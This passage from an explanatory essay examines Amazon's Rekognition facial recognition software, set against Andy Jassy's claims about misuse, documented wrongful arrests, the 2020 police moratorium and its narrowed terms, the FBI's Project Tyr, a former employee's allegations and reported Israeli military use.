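Jassy was also evasive about the American government. When Jacoby suggested that Amazon had sought business from ICE, he answered "no, not directly", although POGO had revealed in 2018 that Amazon had approached the agency. Matt Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California told Boghani that Amazon's approach meant "waiting until people are really harmed".

### The arrests that came to light

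Jassy predicted that if police abused facial recognition, "that will come out", because people who feel wrongly accused don't keep quiet about it.

At least two wrongful arrests had already happened by then. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019, and police in Detroit arrested Michael Oliver that July, both after false matches, according to *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by the ACLU's Yu and Wessler. Neither case became widely known until 2020. Nothing links them to Rekognition, so they don't contradict what Jassy said about Amazon's record, but they show that the lack of widely known cases in September 2019 was weak evidence that none had occurred.

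The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in January 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the total at 15 by June 2026. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a Kentucky detective. His case appears to bring the total to at least 16, since the ACLU did not list Kentucky among its states. Counts vary with the criteria, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) put the number of documented cases at nine or more in March 2026.

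The table shows how some of these cases became public.

| Person | Date of arrest | How the case became public | Software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robert Williams | January 2020 | ACLU complaint and press reports, then a lawsuit | Michigan's state system |
| Kimberlee Williams | June 2021 | ACLU letters to police in April 2026 | Unknown |
| Jason Killinger | September 2023 | Lawsuit | A casino's system |
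| Alain Vizcay Osorio | 2024 | Lawsuit | Not identified |
| Robert Dillon | August 2024 | Press reports, then a lawsuit | Florida's state system |
| Angela Lipps | July 2025 | Press reports, then a lawsuit | Not identified |
| A man named Richardson | Not stated | His lawyer and local television | Not identified |

Lawsuits and news reports also publicised the arrests of Parks, Oliver, Randal Quran Reid, Porcha Woodruff, Christopher Gatlin, Alonzo Sawyer and Trevis Williams. The ACLU lists two more men, Javier Lorenzano-Nunez and Beau Burgess, without explaining how their cases became public.

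Jassy was right that some abuse would come out, but it could take years. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. The ACLU of Maryland says police there hid the face match from the court when they applied for warrants. Letters made the case public nearly five years after her arrest.

The known cases also tend to involve people who could prove their innocence. Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. Action News Jax reported that Richardson's lawyer produced timesheets placing Richardson at work in North Carolina when somebody sold a stolen vehicle in Jacksonville. The sheriff's office denied that facial recognition was the deciding factor in the arrest. Someone who was home alone at the time of the crime would find it much harder to get charges dropped, and might never find out about the match.

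These arrests also test Jassy's guidance that a match should be only one piece of evidence. According to Osorio's complaint, his local police department had the same rule, but the detective failed to verify the match adequately. Jassy had said that the law on evidence would protect people. In November 2026 a federal judge agreed that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", but by then Osorio had already been to jail. Corroboration can also fail. Yu and Wessler describe at least seven wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the lookalike found by the software out of a police photo line-up.

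Suspending customers would not have reached every case, either, because a supplier that watched only its police customers would have missed two of the searches. Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, reported that Killinger's arrest in Reno, Nevada, followed a match by the Peppermill casino. In Kimberlee Williams's case, somebody on an email list of police and private investigators ran a bank's security picture through unknown software and sent back her name.

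No known wrongful arrest has been traced to Rekognition. The match that led to Dillon's arrest came from a system running algorithms from the company Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The AI Incident Database's entry on the earlier cases names Clearview AI and several state or local systems, but not Amazon. This gives some support to Jassy's claim about his own product, but the support is limited because the software in several cases is unknown and 11 of the 14 arrests on the ACLU's April 2026 list took place after Amazon had halted police use.

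## The police moratorium and what has happened since, 2020 to 2026

A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, on May 25, 2020, and protests spread across the United States. Five days later, Jassy asked on Twitter how many more people had to die, and wrote, "We need better than what we're getting from courts and political leaders." The Intercept, a news site, found this hard to reconcile with Amazon's sales of Rekognition to police. Jacob Snow, who had written up the ACLU's test on members of Congress, told the site that if Jassy really stood with Black people, Amazon should stop the sales. The Intercept repeatedly asked Amazon and Jassy whether police could use Rekognition to identify people protesting police violence, but neither replied.

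It is consistent to want police to have modern tools and to want them to stop killing people. But the post is in tension with Jassy's argument to Frontline that existing evidence law would protect people from bad arrests, because courts enforce that law and Jassy now thought the country needed better from its courts.

### The announcement of June 10, 2020

Amazon announced its moratorium in a 102-word blog post on June 10. For one year, the police would not be allowed to use the company's facial recognition software. Organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using it. *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* (Vanian, 2020) reports that one of them, Marinus Analytics, works with police to rescue victims. Police could therefore presumably still benefit from some searches run by these organisations.

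Amazon said it imposed the moratorium because Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge" of regulation, and a year might give it enough time. The moratorium reversed the position Jassy had taken in 2019, when he defended selling to police while Congress decided on a law. Amazon did not concede that the software was less accurate, or its own safeguards weaker, than Jassy had claimed.

It is unclear how much of this was Jassy's decision. CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* noted that the post had no named author. Amazon did not say why it acted then, according to Pisani's Associated Press report *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (2020). Jassy ran the division that sold Rekognition, so he presumably took part.

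In September, Jassy criticised the police again after a grand jury charged no officer with the death of Breonna Taylor, whom police in Louisville, Kentucky, had shot during a search. UpContent's *AWS' Andy Jassy Slams Breonna Taylor Verdict* quotes his posts at length. He opposed defunding the police but thought many departments needed to change their culture from "authoritarians to guardians". That belief is a good reason to doubt that a recommended threshold will restrain those departments, but his posts don't mention facial recognition.

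Earlier that week, on June 8, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company had stopped selling facial recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Shortly after Amazon's announcement, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law. Amazon's commitment was the weakest of the three because it would expire after a year even if Congress did nothing.

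Evan Greer of Fight for the Future called the moratorium "nothing more than a public relations stunt". Greer predicted that Amazon would spend the year making the software more accurate and then lobby for weak rules that let it profit. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU welcomed the decision but told Vanian that the threat to civil rights would not disappear in a year.

The moratorium also cost Amazon little, as far as outsiders could tell. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University, had searched public records and found only two American agencies using or testing Rekognition, in Washington County and Orlando. Orlando had decided against it. Garvie told Pisani that the decision was "an important symbolic step", but that Amazon was not a major supplier to police. Her count may be too low, since Jassy had told Frontline that he didn't think AWS knew how many police departments used the service.

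### The extension and the narrower wording

The announcement was so short that it left basic questions open. On June 16, the Office of Rep. Gomez (2020) released a letter in which Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, asked Bezos about them:

- Would Amazon stop selling Rekognition to police, and did the moratorium apply to existing contracts?
- Would it keep developing the software in the meantime?
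- Did the moratorium cover federal agencies such as ICE?
- Would Amazon submit the software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology for testing before police could use it again?
- What would happen if Congress had passed no law after a year?

Gomez added eleven older requests, some from 2018, that he said Amazon had largely ignored or answered badly. One was for Amazon to say whether it audited police use of Rekognition for secret surveillance. If it did, Jassy's claim that there had been no reports of misuse would have been much stronger.

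Amazon answered Gomez's last question in May 2021, three weeks before the moratorium was due to end. Dastin (2021), in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, reported that the company was extending it until further notice. Amazon gave no reason. Activists had demanded that month that it make the ban permanent. The ACLU (2021) welcomed the extension but wanted governments to end police use of the technology, whichever company sold it. Greer had been too pessimistic about the timing, because Amazon did not resume sales to police after a year. But the extension set no condition for ending the moratorium, so Amazon could lift it without waiting for a law.

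The moratorium's scope also changed. In the blog post, Amazon had described it as covering "police use" of its facial recognition technology. In January 2024, an Amazon spokesperson described a moratorium on police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations", and said it was false to suggest that Amazon had relaxed it.

The spokesperson was right that the narrower wording was not new. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, an archived copy of AWS's service terms from June 24, 2020, did not mention the moratorium, and the limit to criminal investigations appeared on June 26. Amazon therefore narrowed its promise within 16 days of making it, in a legal document that few people other than its customers would read. It used much the same wording in its 2022 statement to shareholders.

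The narrower wording lets police do much more, such as use Rekognition's other features to find guns in pictures or estimate a person's gender. The terms also expressly allow them to compare faces to find missing people. Read literally, the moratorium would not stop police from identifying peaceful protesters, since protesting is not a crime and there would be no criminal investigation. AWS might still object under its other rules, but the blog post appeared to have ruled out tracking protesters, which was the civil rights groups' main fear in 2018.

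The terms also require law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition in criminal investigations to disclose this publicly, which seems odd given the moratorium on such use. Amazon told shareholders that it had revised its terms in early 2020, before the moratorium, to require disclosures, so the clause may be left over from then. It could also apply to features other than face comparison, or to agencies that Amazon does not count as police departments.

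### The FBI's Project Tyr

In January 2024, it became a practical question whether the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) counts as a police department. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported a new entry in the Justice Department's public list of its AI systems. The FBI was in the "initiation" phase of Project Tyr, which would customise Rekognition to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and videos it had lawfully acquired.

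Most of that list needs no face matching. Computer Weekly explained that customers call Rekognition's functions separately and need permission for each, so an agency can search pictures for guns without being able to search them for faces. The phrase "other identifying information" is worrying because it could mean a number plate or a face. FedScoop cited a 2019 report that the FBI had begun a trial of Rekognition's face matching on surveillance video in 2018, but the Justice Department would not say what had become of it.

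Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure indicated that the FBI was violating the moratorium. This is true but not very reassuring, because the disclosure contained so little. Computer Weekly had asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies and whether Amazon had blocked the FBI from using the face functions. Amazon answered neither question in its reply. It could have settled the matter by saying that the FBI could not use face comparison, if that was true.

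Matt Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California told FedScoop that supplying Rekognition to the Justice Department would raise "serious questions" about whether Amazon had broken its promise and deceived people. That goes too far if the FBI was using Rekognition only to detect objects, since even the 2020 blog post mentioned only facial recognition. If the FBI was comparing faces, Cagle would have a strong case that Amazon broke the promise as the public understood it, though perhaps not as the service terms stated it.

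The National Institute of Standards and Technology answered another of Gomez's questions when it confirmed to FedScoop that Amazon had not voluntarily submitted its algorithms for testing. Wood had offered to work with the institute five years earlier.

### Charles Forrest's allegations about British police

Charles Forrest, a former senior account manager at AWS, accuses the company of breaking the moratorium in the United Kingdom. AWS dismissed him in 2023. He says it did so because he had complained internally about illegal sales, including the sale of Rekognition to VisionLabs, a company with a Russian owner. Amazon says it dismissed him for gross misconduct, including refusing to work his contractual hours.

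According to documents from his case, the Police National Database, which British forces share, had used Amazon's facial recognition on millions of mugshots, and police body cameras used it too. Biometric Update had not verified the documents when it published *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, and thought that some passages wrongly treated any use of AWS as use of Rekognition. This is a serious weakness in the documents, because a police force can store its mugshots on AWS's servers and search them with another company's software.

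Amazon first responded that "a self-imposed moratorium does not amount to a legal obligation". Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition used in Russia despite sanctions, says former employee* took this as an admission that Amazon had broken its promise. AWS then denied that it had breached the moratorium. Both statements can be true, but the first did not help Amazon's case, because a company that has kept a promise doesn't usually begin by saying it isn't binding.

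A less dramatic explanation may be that Amazon had never publicly promised to shut down existing police accounts, as Biometric Update's *Amazon firm* notes. Gomez had asked about this. The article also cites Financial Times reporting that British police kept and used Rekognition after June 2020. But most people would assume from an announcement of a moratorium on "police use" that the police had stopped using it.

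The procedural rulings published so far have not resolved the question. The Employment Tribunals' judgment in *Mr C Forrest v Amazon Web Services EMEASARL UK Branch* records that a judge refused in June 2024 to throw out either side's case. Forrest had accused Amazon's side of forging documents. The judge saw no evidence of fraud at that stage and left the disputed facts to a full hearing.

A tribunal also struck out claims by Forrest because he had missed a deadline for a list of issues. In June 2025, the Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned that decision because the tribunal had not first considered whether a fair trial was still possible, according to *EAT sets key precedents on striking out for non-compliance*, a summary by Cloisters, the barristers' chambers that represented him. Neither ruling concerned whether British police had used Rekognition, and a final judgment might not settle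 that question because Forrest's claims are about how Amazon treated him.

### The Israeli military's photographs

Jassy told Frontline that AWS would cut off any government that abused facial recognition. After Jassy became chief executive, Amazon repeated the promise to shareholders in 2022. It said AWS would suspend or terminate access to Rekognition "if we determine" that a customer was breaking its terms.

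In November 2026, the Guardian reported on a case that tests this promise. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises the investigation, which relied on leaked documents and military sources. Early in the war in Gaza, an Israeli military department known as Rolling Stone reportedly uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv to use Rekognition. Soldiers had routinely photographed Palestinians at checkpoints, including people displaced by Israeli air strikes. The military reportedly used Rekognition to identify hostages and people it suspected of terrorism. It would not discuss its operational contracts with the Jerusalem Post.

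None of this would break the moratorium, which applies to police departments. It is less clear whether it meets Jassy's standard of documented misuse. Few people would object to a search for hostages, but collecting the faces of displaced people at checkpoints, when most are presumably not suspected of anything, looks much more like the mass surveillance that Washington County's policy prohibited.

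The public evidence also falls short of the proof Jassy asked for. The Guardian's article did not show the documents, as ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026) noted. According to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, a summary on a site that tracks AI incidents, the documents do not establish which thresholds the military used, whether people reviewed the matches, or whether Rekognition decided any particular arrest. The New York Times had earlier reported that commercial facial recognition misidentified some civilians in Gaza as terrorists, but the Jerusalem Post does not link those errors to Amazon's software.

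The missing threshold matters a great deal with so many photos. If all 3.5 million were in one searchable database, a single search would produce about seven false matches at the error rate in the ACLU's 2018 test, which used a threshold of 80. It would produce about four at iBeta's rate for a threshold of 95, and at most about 0.02 at the rate in AWS's own test for a threshold of 99. Searches using drone footage or images of a crowd could produce many more false matches.

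AWS told the Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, and that it does not discuss customers without their consent. AWS has good reason not to look, since a hospital would not want it going through its files. But without that visibility, it is unclear how Jassy knew in 2019 that the "vast majority" of police users were following AWS's guidance, unless the police had told him.

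AWS can, however, tell which accounts pay for Rekognition, since it cited its billing records when it denied Forrest's allegation about VisionLabs. It could at least ask a military customer what the software is for. In this case it may not have needed to ask, because Rolling Stone reportedly notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024.

Even with proof, Amazon might be unable to act. It supplies the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus, whose reported terms bar it from suspending Israeli agencies. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, the Israeli side feared that Amazon or Google might give in to employees or shareholders and withdraw services over human rights abuses in the occupied territories. If the reported terms are accurate, Amazon gave up the power to suspend these customers, which was the only penalty Jassy had offered as a safeguard.

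### The law Amazon was waiting for

Congress has not passed a law on police use of facial recognition, more than six years after Amazon gave it a year to do so. Amazon told Computer Weekly in 2024 that it still wanted governments to regulate the technology and was ready to help "if requested".

Cities and states acted sooner. By May 2021, 15 cities and towns, including Boston and Jackson, Mississippi, had prohibited police use of facial recognition, as had Virginia and Vermont, according to the ACLU. Some of these bans were short-lived. In 2022, Virginia replaced its ban with a law that lets police use approved software under certain conditions. By the end of 2024, about 15 states had some limit on police use, so Jassy's warning of 50 different state laws had partly come true. The differences hardly burden Amazon, though, as long as it doesn't let police use its face comparison in investigations.

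Police can easily get facial recognition without Amazon. Garvie pointed out in 2020 that many agencies relied on lesser-known suppliers, such as NEC of Japan and the European companies Idemia and Cognitec. Several of the wrongful arrests that later came to light began with a search of a state's own system, and another began with a search of a casino's system.

State and local police can also get face searches through federal agencies. The FBI lets them search its mugshot database, and a city's ban on buying or using the software may not stop an officer from asking another agency to run a search. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether local police could use Rekognition's face functions through the FBI, and Amazon did not answer that either.
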